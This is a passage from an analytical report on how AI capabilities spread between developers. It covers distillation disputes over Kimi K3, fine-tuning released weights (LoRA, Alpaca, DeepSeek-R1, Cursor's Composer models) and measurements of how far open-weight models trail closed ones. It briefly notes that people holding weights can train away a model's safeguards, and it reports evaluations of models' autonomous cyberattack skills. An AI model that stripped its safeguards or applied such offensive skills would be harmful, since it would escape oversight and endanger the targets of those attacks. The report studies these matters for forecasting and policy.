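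There is some evidence that K3 learned from text written by Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Lambert attributes this kind of mistake to fine-tuning on another model's output, but K3 could also have picked it up from Claude's answers on public web pages. In either case, the mistake doesn't show how much Claude's text improved K3.

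The dispute continued in November. The Straits Times reported that US Commerce Department officials had raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their own regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection of their output.

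### Whether distillation explains China's progress

A US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also mattered.

Chinese companies have good reason to distil because they are short of advanced chips and reinforcement learning uses a lot of computation. If an American company's computers generate the example solutions, Chinese companies can use more of their own chips for training. Anthropic argues that people who don't know about distillation wrongly take Chinese progress as a sign that export controls on chips have failed.

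Lambert thinks distillation used to matter more. When developers got most of their post-training gains from fine-tuning on example answers, a million good examples from Claude or GPT could bring a model close to the frontier. Now that reinforcement learning accounts for more of the gains, he thinks distillation mainly helps a developer get started in a new field, and might save it a few months there.

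Beren thinks losing access to American models altogether would not hurt Chinese developers much. They could pay experts in China to write solutions, as American companies do, but currently prefer distillation because it is much cheaper and easier. They could also do without example solutions, since DeepSeek trained one early reasoning model from a base model with reinforcement learning alone, although this was less efficient and the model behaved oddly in some ways. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* also predicts that a permanent cut-off would be only a temporary setback, and that it would hurt independent companies more than large ones with plenty of their own data.

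Lambert and Brand add that if distillation were enough to catch up, anyone could match K3 by training on its answers. They don't expect this to happen.

Many of these people have something to gain from the argument. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic also supports export controls. Beren's company distils other models, and Lambert wants open models to succeed. A fair test would need two training runs with the same base model and reinforcement learning, with only one using a closed model's answers. Brand doubts that any company will publish such a test, because the company would have to reveal how it obtained those answers.

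The record so far supports a smaller role for distillation than the agencies claim. If Anthropic counted correctly, the large number of exchanges shows that several companies thought the answers were worth collecting, but not that they needed those answers to make progress. SCSP is worried about distillation but accepts that Chinese engineering has improved and that test scores can't show which gains came from engineering and which from distillation.

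### Why distillation belongs with reproduction

Three questions help decide whether distillation is closer to copying or reproduction: whether the follower has the original weights, whether it must run its own training, and whether it needs continued access to the original model.

| Route to the capability | Holds the original weights | Runs its own training | Depends on continued access |
|---|---|---|---|
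| Copying the weights | Yes | No | No |
| Using the model through a service | No | No | Yes |
| Distillation through a service | No | Yes | Only while collecting answers |
| Reproduction without a teacher | No | Yes | No |

Distillation is therefore a form of reproduction that depends on the teacher model only until the follower has collected its answers. The student has its own weights, often with a different architecture, and the follower needs chips, engineers and a base model to train it. If the teacher's developer cuts off access, the student still works and the follower keeps the answers it has collected.

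The follower needs access to each new teacher it wants to learn from. Anthropic alleged that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours. A developer that relies on distillation can fall behind if its rivals stop offering their best models to the public. Open-weight teachers don't pose this problem, because the developer can download the weights and generate as many answers as it likes.

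A distiller gets a sample of a model's answers and has to train another model on them. Moonshot still had to train the 2.8 trillion weights of K3, whatever it learned from Claude. A thief who copied Claude's weights would have the whole model at once, including abilities that nobody had thought to ask about, and could run it without training anything. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think-tank, described distillation to The Economist by saying that "China is, in effect, stealing the weights of our best AI models", which is wrong if taken literally.

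McGuire said "in effect", so he may have meant that the economic harm is similar. His claim is reasonable if a rival can cheaply acquire a skill that the first developer spent a great deal to create, but it applies only to skills that transfer well. The two problems also call for different defences. Perfect security for stored weights would not stop customers from training on a model's answers. Restricting the service would make distillation harder, but would not protect the weights from a thief who had broken into the developer's network.

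### The effect on waiting time

In the waiting-time formula, distillation reduces the effective compute gap. If a developer with a tenth of the original budget uses distillation to cut its compute needs to a third, its effective gap is 10/3, or 3.3-fold. If algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.41-fold, the wait falls from 1.6 years to ln 3.3 / ln 4.23, or about 0.8 years. The table shows how the wait changes with the size of the saving and the rate of algorithmic progress, *e*, for a follower whose budget stays flat.

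| Saving from distillation | Effective gap | Wait if *e* is 3 | Wait if *e* is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10-fold | 1.6 years | 0.87 years |
| 3-fold | 3.3-fold | 0.83 years | 0.46 years |
| 6-fold | 1.7-fold | 0.35 years | 0.19 years |

A threefold saving shortens the wait by about nine months if *e* is 3 and five months if *e* is 10, regardless of the size of the original gap. MIRI's 16-fold estimate already includes some distillation, so a forecaster who uses it should subtract less.

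The shortest waits in the table are also too optimistic because they leave the follower too little time to do the work. A wait of 0.19 years is about ten weeks, barely longer than the median training run for a notable model in 2025. The follower also has to collect the teacher's answers, which it can't start doing until it has access to the teacher, and do its own reinforcement learning. If the original developer uses a new model privately for six months before offering it to customers, the follower's wait grows from 0.8 years to 1.3. Without a teacher it would have waited 1.6 years, so the delay removes more than half of the time saved.

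## Fine-tuning and further training on released weights

DeepSeek made its distilled models by continuing to train models that Alibaba and Meta had released. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make a new model in the same way. The further training can take anywhere from a few hours on eight chips to more computation than the original training run.

### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation

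Full fine-tuning works like the original training but starts from the finished weights, all of which can change. It takes far more memory than running the model because the computer has to store several extra numbers for each weight to work out how to adjust it. A common setup uses about 16 bytes per weight. Fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights therefore needs about 112 GB, which is too much for a single 80 GB chip, while holding the same model at 16 bits per weight needs only 14 GB.

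Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021, avoids most of this cost. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. A language model stores most of its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices. Suppose that one of them, *W*, has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns. The developer trains two thin matrices, *B* with 8,192 rows and 16 columns and *A* with 16 rows and 8,192 columns, and replaces *W* with:

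*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

The matrix *BA* is the same size as *W*, so the correction can change every entry of *W*, but not independently, because each row of *BA* is a weighted sum of the 16 rows of *A*. The number 16 is called the rank of the correction.

*W* has 8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864 entries, while *A* and *B* together have 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144, or 0.4% as many. At 16 bits per number, *W* takes up 134 megabytes, and *A* and *B* together take up about half a megabyte. The computer still has to load *W* and calculate with it, so LoRA reduces only the extra memory that training requires.

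A low rank suits modest changes, such as a new tone or output format. Developers who want to teach a model a lot of new material usually raise the rank or train all the weights. At a rank of 4,096, *A* and *B* would have as many entries as *W*, so there would be no saving.

### What further training has cost

The best-known low-cost example is Alpaca, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2023) released 17 days after Meta announced LLaMA. The team paid OpenAI less than $500 to have one of its GPT-3.5 models write 52,000 instructions with answers. It then spent less than $100 fine-tuning the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA on them for three hours on eight A100 chips. The team wrote that academics had lacked a strong pre-trained model and good examples to train it on, and that Meta had just supplied the model.

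In a small blind comparison, Alpaca's five student developers preferred its answer 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. However, later work on imitation models found that raters tend to mistake good style for accuracy. Alpaca also made basic errors, such as naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of the project's leaders, told The Stanford Daily that much of Alpaca's performance came from LLaMA (*How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT*, 2023).

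Small models are now often trained much further than Alpaca was. *Glasseek* (2026), which trains a model to carry out long web searches, started from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. Training on examples took 15 hours on 16 chips, and reinforcement learning took 48 hours on 32 chips. The total was 1,776 chip-hours, about 70 times as many as Alpaca took. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, that would cost roughly $3,600 to $5,300, which many university groups could still afford.

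The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) puts the additional cost of turning DeepSeek's V3 base model into R1, its competitor to OpenAI's o1, at $294,000. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned through reinforcement learning alone, on 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours. R1 itself took another 80 hours on the same number of chips, and preparing its training examples took 5,000 chip-hours. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, priced at $2 each.

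That is about a twentieth of the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3's final run. Estimates of V3's full cost range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. DeepSeek owned V3, so no capability spread between companies when it built R1. But it had published V3's weights in December 2024, so another company with the right method could have started from the same weights.

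### Commercial models built with Chinese weights

Cursor, an American company that makes an AI code editor, released its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026. The launch post did not say that Cursor had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot soon confirmed that it had, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), and said Cursor was using Kimi K2.5 under an authorised commercial partnership. A Cursor co-founder called the omission "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Anyone measuring reproduction from launch announcements alone could have mistaken Composer 2 for a model Cursor had trained from scratch.

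*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes the training. Cursor chose K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights, after comparing how well several models knew and followed code. It continued pre-training on a large amount of text, mostly code, and then fine-tuned the model briefly on coding tasks. Finally, it applied reinforcement learning in simulated versions of its own editor, rewarding correct and concise solutions. Cursor trained all the weights rather than adding a small correction, as LoRA does.

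Cursor still had to do the engineering for further training after it downloaded the weights. It ran reinforcement learning on chips in three regions and trained the model in virtual machines, each with a full programming environment. Its software can manage hundreds of thousands of these machines in one cluster. A firm that can only fine-tune a small model on rented chips could not repeat this, even though it can download the same weights.

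Thinking Machines used K2.5 and other open models differently, to write training text for Inkling. Axios reported in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) that this happened in the final training phase. Thinking Machines says it was only the first step of post-training and took a small fraction of the compute. Most of the post-training compute went into reinforcement learning, in which the model made more than 30 million attempts at tasks.

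Thinking Machines trained Inkling from scratch rather than modifying K2.5's weights. It used 45 trillion tokens, with 41 billion of the model's 975 billion weights active for each token. By the usual rule of six operations per active weight per token, pre-training took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Inkling is therefore a reproduction, with two kinds of help from Chinese developers, since its mixture-of-experts design also largely follows DeepSeek-V3. *Thinking Machine Lab’s Inkling Model Targets Trust and Flexibility in Open-Source AI* (Weijin Research, 2026) credits this help for much of the company's speed in catching up. That is plausible, but nobody has published a comparison with a version trained without it.

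### Whether fine-tuning can add what the base model lacks

Reinforcement learning can reward good attempts only if the model produces some. V3 Base could already solve 15.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that this rose to 77.9% as they trained V3 Base into R1-Zero, rewarding correct final answers in the required format and showing it no worked solutions. They conclude that pre-trained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that bringing it out takes hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough compute.

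Later training can also undo some of a model's earlier gains. R1-Zero scored 75.8% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, while the finished R1 scored 71.5%. But R1 was much better at following instructions, scoring 83.3% on a standard test compared with R1-Zero's 46.6%. Both models scored about 30% on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge.

When Cursor trained Composer 2 with reinforcement learning, the model's average score and its best-of-*K* score both rose. Best-of-*K* counts a problem as solved if any of *K* attempts succeeds. Some researchers think that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. If that were its only effect, the average should rise while best-of-*K* stayed flat. Cursor took the rise in both as a sign that the model was learning to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

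A rise in best-of-*K* is weaker evidence of a new skill than it looks, because it can also happen when training makes a model more reliable at something it could already do occasionally. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. For a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1.6%. If training raises *p* to 20%, that chance rises to 97%. Whether the skill is new or just more reliable hardly matters to a user, since a skill that appears once in 1,000 attempts is not much use.

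Missing knowledge is harder to add through reinforcement learning, so Cursor continued pre-training first. To test the value of this step, it gave copies of a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of extra pre-training on code, then put each through the same reinforcement learning. Copies that had become better at predicting code received higher rewards.

Composer 2's gains over its base model depend heavily on the test. The table includes Moonshot's reported scores for K2.5 because Cursor got lower scores when it ran the same tests with its own software.

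| Test | Kimi K2.5, as run by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, as reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0% | No score | 61.3% |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 50.8% | 61.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.0% | 73.7% |

CursorBench consists of tasks from the work of Cursor's engineers, and Cursor designed the training to resemble that work. K2.5 gained 25 percentage points on this benchmark and passed Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which scored 58.2%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing bugs, it gained less than one point over the score Moonshot reported. The training made K2.5 much better at the work Cursor wanted it to do, but much of the improvement may be specific to that work.

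In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, published in August 2025 with its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained gpt-oss further to increase its dangerous skills in biology and cybersecurity. Even then, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had released that April and had already judged to be below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, gpt-oss was at most slightly ahead of other open-weight models. The study supports the idea that a base model limits what further training can achieve, but only for the models and the effort of that time. OpenAI also had an interest in showing that its release was safe. As Özcan and colleagues point out, people who have a model's weights can also train away its safeguards, sometimes by accident.

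There is no sign yet of a fixed ceiling on what developers can add to a downloaded model. With a small budget, they mostly bring out abilities that the original training almost produced. With a large one, they can continue pre-training, add knowledge and train the model on new tasks, as the original developer would to improve it. Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, released two months later, from the same K2.5 weights. Composer 2 scored 61.7% on Terminal-Bench, and with more training Composer 2.5 reached 69.3%. That was still well below the 82.7% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best closed model on that test.

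### How a release makes the next model cheaper

A release gives everyone a model and reduces what they have to spend to make a better one. The final training runs for DeepSeek's V3 and R1 together cost about $5.9 million. A company with a tenth of that, $590,000, could not have paid for both, but if it started from V3's published weights, it could have paid for R1's training twice. Under the waiting-time formula, the company would not have had to wait for cheaper compute if it used the weights, but would have waited 1.6 years without them at the lower rate of algorithmic progress. It would still have needed DeepSeek's method and people who could make it work.

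The saving is much smaller when most of the compute goes into the further training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* puts 85% of that model's total compute in Cursor's additional training, which leaves 15% for Moonshot's earlier training of K2.5. Without K2.5, Cursor would have needed only about 18% more compute than it spent. By the formula, with algorithms improving threefold a year, Cursor could have made up that difference by waiting only about six weeks. Cursor probably saved more time than this, because it didn't have to build a pre-training dataset or learn how to keep such a large run stable.

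A released model speeds up reproduction most when it is only a short training run away from the capability someone wants. As developers spend a larger share of their compute on reinforcement learning, a base model without that training will save followers less. But developers can also release the weights they have after reinforcement learning. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* entry lists the finished weights and no base weights, so people who download K2.5 start with Moonshot's post-training already done.

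A release can also discourage developers from reproducing the released model, as it did with GPT-2, but those who want a stronger model still have a reason to train, and the release gives them a better starting point. They can also learn training techniques by working on the downloaded model. Cursor says it is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute, and plans to use the techniques and data it developed for Composer.

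### When further training exceeds the original run

By its own figures, Cursor used nearly six times as much compute on Composer 2.5 as Moonshot had used on the model it started from, Kimi K2.5, which accounted for 15% of the total. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* splits that 15% equally between K2.5 and its predecessor, K2, which allows a rough estimate of the total. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes training K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens, and the model uses 32 billion weights for each token. By the rule of thumb of six FLOP per weight per token, that training took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If that was 7.5% of the total, Cursor's own share was about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to Epoch's speculative estimate for o1. The calculation relies on a secondary report and a rule of thumb, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

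Compute alone is a poor test of whether a model is still a copy after further training, though it would be odd to call it one when most of its training happened after the download. A developer could use ten times the original compute on a badly designed run and end up with a model no better than the one it downloaded. DeepSeek, by contrast, made V3 much better at mathematics with further training that cost a twentieth as much as V3's final run.

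A better test is whether the downloaded model could already do the task. If K2.5 could translate a contract, then Cursor got that ability by copying, however much it spent afterwards. K2.5 scored only 36% on CursorBench, so Cursor can't have copied the ability to score 61%. It had to train for that, reproducing what some closed models could already do. One model can therefore contain both copied and reproduced capabilities.

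The test is less clear for abilities that a model shows only occasionally, as with V3 Base and competition mathematics. A useful guide is how much further training it takes to make the ability reliable. If a few hours of fine-tuning are enough, anyone who downloads the weights nearly has the ability too, and a forecaster should count it as copied. Most people who have the weights won't get an ability that takes months of reinforcement learning and a specialised engineering team.

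Composer 2.5 shows that Cursor can carry out a very large training run, but not that it can make a base model. If developers had stopped releasing weights in May 2026, Cursor could have kept improving K2.5, but it would have had to train its own base model to move to a newer design. If Cursor's model trained from scratch succeeds, the company will no longer depend on other developers' weights.

The table compares the ways of getting a capability, from those that leave the follower least to do to those that leave it most.

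| Case | What the follower receives | What it must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | The finished model, often without documentation and always without permission | A way to steal the file, software and chips to run it, and secrecy |
| Released weights | The finished model, with a licence and usually some documentation and code | Chips to run it, or a host's fee |
| Fine-tuned copy | Weights that already have most of the general abilities it needs | Examples or practice tasks, engineers, and anything from a few chip-hours to more compute than the original run |
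| Distilled model | A sample of the teacher's answers, or its probabilities if the weights are available | A base model, a training run, and access to the teacher while collecting answers |
| Retraining from a published recipe | The method, and sometimes the code and data | Compute for a full run, any missing data, and engineers who can make the recipe work |
| Independent rediscovery | At most the knowledge that the capability is possible | Its own methods and data, engineers, and compute for failed experiments as well as the final run |

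## What the measured gap between open and closed models shows

Cases such as GPT-3 and o1 show how long it took to match a single model. Several organisations also measure how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones across the field. Their results for 2026 range from about one to seven months, and they disagree on whether the gap is shrinking. Much of the difference comes from which tests they use, which skills they assess and what date they measure the gap from.

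### The backward-looking and the forward-looking gap

The backward-looking gap is how long ago the closed frontier stood where the best open-weight model stands now. The forward-looking gap is how long an open-weight model will take to reach today's closed frontier. People who talk about "the gap" usually mean the backward-looking one, because the other is a forecast, according to the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

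Suppose the best closed model scores 160 on an index and the best open-weight model scores 152, and these top scores rise by 16 and 12 points a year. The best closed score passed 152 six months ago (8/16 of a year), so the backward-looking gap is six months. The best open-weight score will reach 160 in eight months (8/12 of a year), so the forward-looking gap is eight months. After a year at these rates, the scores will be 176 and 164, and the backward-looking gap will have grown to nine months. If the best open-weight score rose by 24 points a year instead, it would reach 160 in four months and catch up with the best closed score in a year.

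If an open model reaches today's frontier eight months from now, the backward-looking gap on that day will be eight months. A backward-looking gap measured today is therefore the time open models took to reach an earlier frontier, and it doesn't reflect any jump the frontier has made since.

Such a jump came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but offered it only to selected organisations that defend software. In July, scaling01 estimated that Moonshot's new open-weight model, Kimi K3, was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier on Epoch AI's capability index. scaling01 also extended past trends to forecast that a Chinese model would first match Mythos Preview 8.6 to 11 months after its launch.

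### Three ways of measuring general ability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had lagged behind closed models by an average of three months since January 2023, or about 7 points. From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the lag was four months, or 8 points, which is roughly the difference between the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

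To get the later figure, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest score so far on each day of the period and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It tested significance by recalculating the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results. An open model counted as level if it won in at least 5% of these recalculations, which is a generous rule. If Epoch had required the open model's own score to be higher, the gap would have been six months.

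Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on this index. GPT-5.1, released on 13 November 2025, scores 149.7, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five days later, scores 153.5. By the strict rule, K2.6 was about five months behind on its release date. By the generous rule, it was less far behind if it beat Gemini 3 Pro in at least 5% of recalculations. The 8-point gap fits the strict rule better, because gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months at 14.3 points a year, scaling01's estimate of OpenAI's pace.

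*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that is designed for comparisons over time. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high to when the open model's weights came out. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model at the start of December 2026, was 175 days behind.

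The best open-weight model overall at that time was Kimi K3.1 Pro. It matched Claude Fable 5.1 and was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, because no better open model had appeared. The gap is therefore smallest on release day and grows until the next open-weight leader arrives. If new leaders came every two months and were each three months behind at release, the average over all days would be four months. Raschka's figures should therefore be lower than Epoch's daily average, even if both used the same tests.

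K3.1 Pro's score is also a partial check on scaling01's forecast. It was higher than that of Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 put within about a point of Mythos Preview on ECI. By that comparison, an open-weight model reached Mythos Preview's level after about seven months, somewhat sooner than forecast. But the forecast was for ECI, and Kimi K3 had looked much closer to the frontier on Artificial Analysis' main index than on ECI.

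Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis argued in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) against using one set of benchmarks for the whole period, because developers improve on each benchmark until its scores no longer distinguish between models. They divided the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools), and chose separate benchmarks for each. They scaled the scores so that the best result in an era was 100, averaged them, and measured how long open models took to match the closed model that began the era.

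OpenAI's o1 began the era of reasoning models in September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 scored 12.1 points lower in January 2025, and an updated R1 closed the gap in May, 8.5 months after o1's release. For agents, Cloutier and colleagues measured the lag from two closed models because experts disagreed on which was the better starting point. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

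### How much depends on the benchmark

DeepSeek took either four months or 8.5 months to catch up with the first reasoning model, depending on the measure. Both figures count from September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. Raschka's figure of 130 days is exactly the time between that release and the release of DeepSeek-R1, so on the index behind his figure, R1 had caught up by the time it came out. On SemiAnalysis' tests it had not, and DeepSeek needed another four months.

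The same thing happened with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. On Raschka's index, Llama 3.1 405B matched it after 71 days. On SemiAnalysis' tests, Llama 3.1 scored 86 and GPT-4o scored 95.5. The first open model to roughly match GPT-4o on those tests was DeepSeek V3, which scored 94.1 in December, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

Measurements of Kimi K3's distance from the frontier vary the most. The table lists several, nearly all from the summer of 2026.

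| Measure | How far behind Kimi K3 was |
|---|---|
| Cloutier and colleagues, agent benchmarks | Ahead of Claude Fable 5, which had come out 37 days earlier |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, nearest closed models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| scaling01, the same index, trend lines | 2.9 months |
| Raschka, Artificial Analysis Progress Index, when the weights came out | 3.1 months |
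| scaling01, ECI, nearest closed models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, ECI, trend lines | 6.1 months |

Scaling01's figures compare Chinese with American models rather than open with closed ones, but K3 was both the leading Chinese model and the leading open-weight model. K3's ECI score was also preliminary.

The rows differ partly because the indexes weight benchmarks differently. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, by scaling01's count, and K3 was good at both. ECI estimates how hard each benchmark is and gives more credit for success on hard ones. K3 did badly on one of the hard ones, a set of mathematics problems called FrontierMath, where it was still behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

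The other difference is how the analyst handles the time between releases. A new model rarely has the same score as an older one, so scaling01 counted back to the closed models scoring just above and just below K3, which gives a range. Trend lines smooth out individual releases, so if K3 was a real leap by a follower, they make it look further behind than it was.

### Cybersecurity

Testing a single skill avoids having to decide how to weight different ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' ability to carry out cyberattacks since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the leading open models four to seven months behind the frontier.

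The lower end comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. Eighteen need only a general technical background, while eight would challenge people with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as two closed models from February at all four levels of difficulty. The preview of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, from April, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

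The upper end comes from longer exercises, in which a model has to attack a simulated network without help. The one AISI describes in detail has 32 steps and about 20 computers, and would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not itself been at the frontier of cyber skills.

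AISI gives the longer exercises less weight because it has only a few of them. A model can also get stuck in them either because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it can't keep to a plan for that long. The simulated networks have no defenders, so the exercises show how the models compare but not how well any would do against a defended target.

Other cyber measurements mostly fall in the upper half of AISI's range. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. An earlier version of that index combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research found a lag of about 5.7 months on 291 tasks rated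 by how long they take people.

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber skills of any open-weight model at its release, but was well below the best closed American models. It did not estimate the lag in months.

### Why the gap is not the reproduction lag

Unlike the reproduction lag, an open-closed gap begins when the original developer releases its model, which may be long after training ended, and it stops only when someone who has matched the model also publishes the weights. The measured gap *G* is therefore a sum:

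*G* = *R* + *W* + *P* − *H*

| Term | Meaning | Evidence on its size |
|---|---|---|
| *R* | Reproduction lag, from the original developer finishing its model to another developer finishing a match | Rarely visible from outside |
| *W* | Further wait until a developer that is willing to publish its weights has a match | Can be several months |
| *P* | Time that developer takes to publish the weights | About two weeks from announcement to weights for Kimi K3 |
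| *H* | Time the original developer held its finished model before release | 218 days for GPT-4, perhaps 114 for Claude Fable 5 |

*H* has a minus sign because holding a model back delays the date from which the gap is measured. *W* and *P* make the gap longer than the reproduction lag, and *H* makes it shorter.

*W* can be large because closed developers often match each other first. In Epoch's data, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed Gemini 3 Pro 23 days after Google released it. That was too soon for OpenAI to have trained GPT-5.2 in response, so the two companies must have been working in parallel. The open model Kimi K2.6 was still below both in April 2026, five months after Gemini 3 Pro came out. Treating the open-closed gap as the reproduction lag would miss that a second company already had the capability.

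The holding times come from Cloutier and colleagues. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before it released the model. For Fable 5, they assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before Fable's release in June. The Fable figure is less certain, partly because the February date is an assumption. Scaling01 also thinks Fable 5 is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview, in which case Anthropic spent part of the 114 days making it.

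Holding times of this length can matter as much as the gap itself. Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 147 days, or 4.8 months. Neither company has published how long it held its model, but suppose Anthropic held Opus 4.5 for 114 days and Moonshot held K2.6 for 30. Then *R* + *W* would be 147 − 30 + 114 = 231 days, or 7.6 months. If Anthropic instead held its model for as long as OpenAI held GPT-4, the sum would be 335 days, or 11 months.

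*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, and warns that GLM-5.3 now has strong abilities of the same kind. On one benchmark, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). This difference could be due to chance.

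Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The lag is nearly six months if measured from 24 February, when Anthropic's employees got access to a version of Mythos Preview, and about two months if measured from June, when ordinary customers could first use a comparable Claude model, Fable 5. All three figures describe the same match on the same test. GLM-5.3 was further behind on Epoch's broader cyber index, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that open-weight models are catching up on dangerous skills.

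*P* may be growing. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, notes that developers are generally taking longer to publish weights after they announce a model. Their reasons have also shifted from safety reviews towards business. RedMonk counts no delay for Meta's Llama 2 and 96 days for Llama 3.1. Meta announced a larger model, Behemoth, but never published its weights, so it could not have closed any gap.

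Which number to use depends on the purpose. A government worried about a rival state needs *R*, since the rival can use a model without publishing it. A software company that wants to know when criminals will be able to download a model as good as today's best closed one needs *G*. The original developer can add *H* to *G*, because it knows about its own model before anyone else does.

### Whether the gap is shrinking

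Cloutier and colleagues conclude that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era. In the early-scaling era, Llama 3.1 405B was the first open model to pass GPT-3.5 Turbo, in July 2024. That was 20 months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT and 17 months after it released GPT-3.5 Turbo through its API. Open models took 8.5 months to catch up in the reasoning era, and 4.8 or six months in the agent era. The time roughly halves at each step if the first figure is 17 months and the last is 4.8, but if the last is six, the second drop is less than a third.

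The pattern also depends on starting with the first closed model of each era. Open developers matched GPT-4o, the last frontier model of the early-scaling era, after seven months, but then needed 8.5 months to match o1. So the wait had already fallen a long way by the end of 2024, and it rose again when OpenAI introduced a new method. Cloutier and colleagues describe the gap as moving in cycles, in which a closed developer jumps ahead and the others work out how, sometimes with the help of distillation.

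Frontier developers have also sped up their releases, from an average of one every 213 days in the early-scaling era to one every 120 days in the reasoning era and one every 51 days in the agent era. Measured in frontier releases rather than months, the gap between open models and the frontier has not narrowed. Open models were between two and three releases behind in the first two eras and about three or four behind in the third, though each release may be a smaller step than before.

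Epoch's figures suggest the gap widened slightly, from three months to four. This change is smaller than the two-month difference between the results under Epoch's generous and strict rules for the 2026 data. In points, the gap grew from about 7 to 8, and the 90% confidence interval for the newer figure is 7 to 11. The older average covers nearly three years and the newer one only five months, so a few releases could account for the change.

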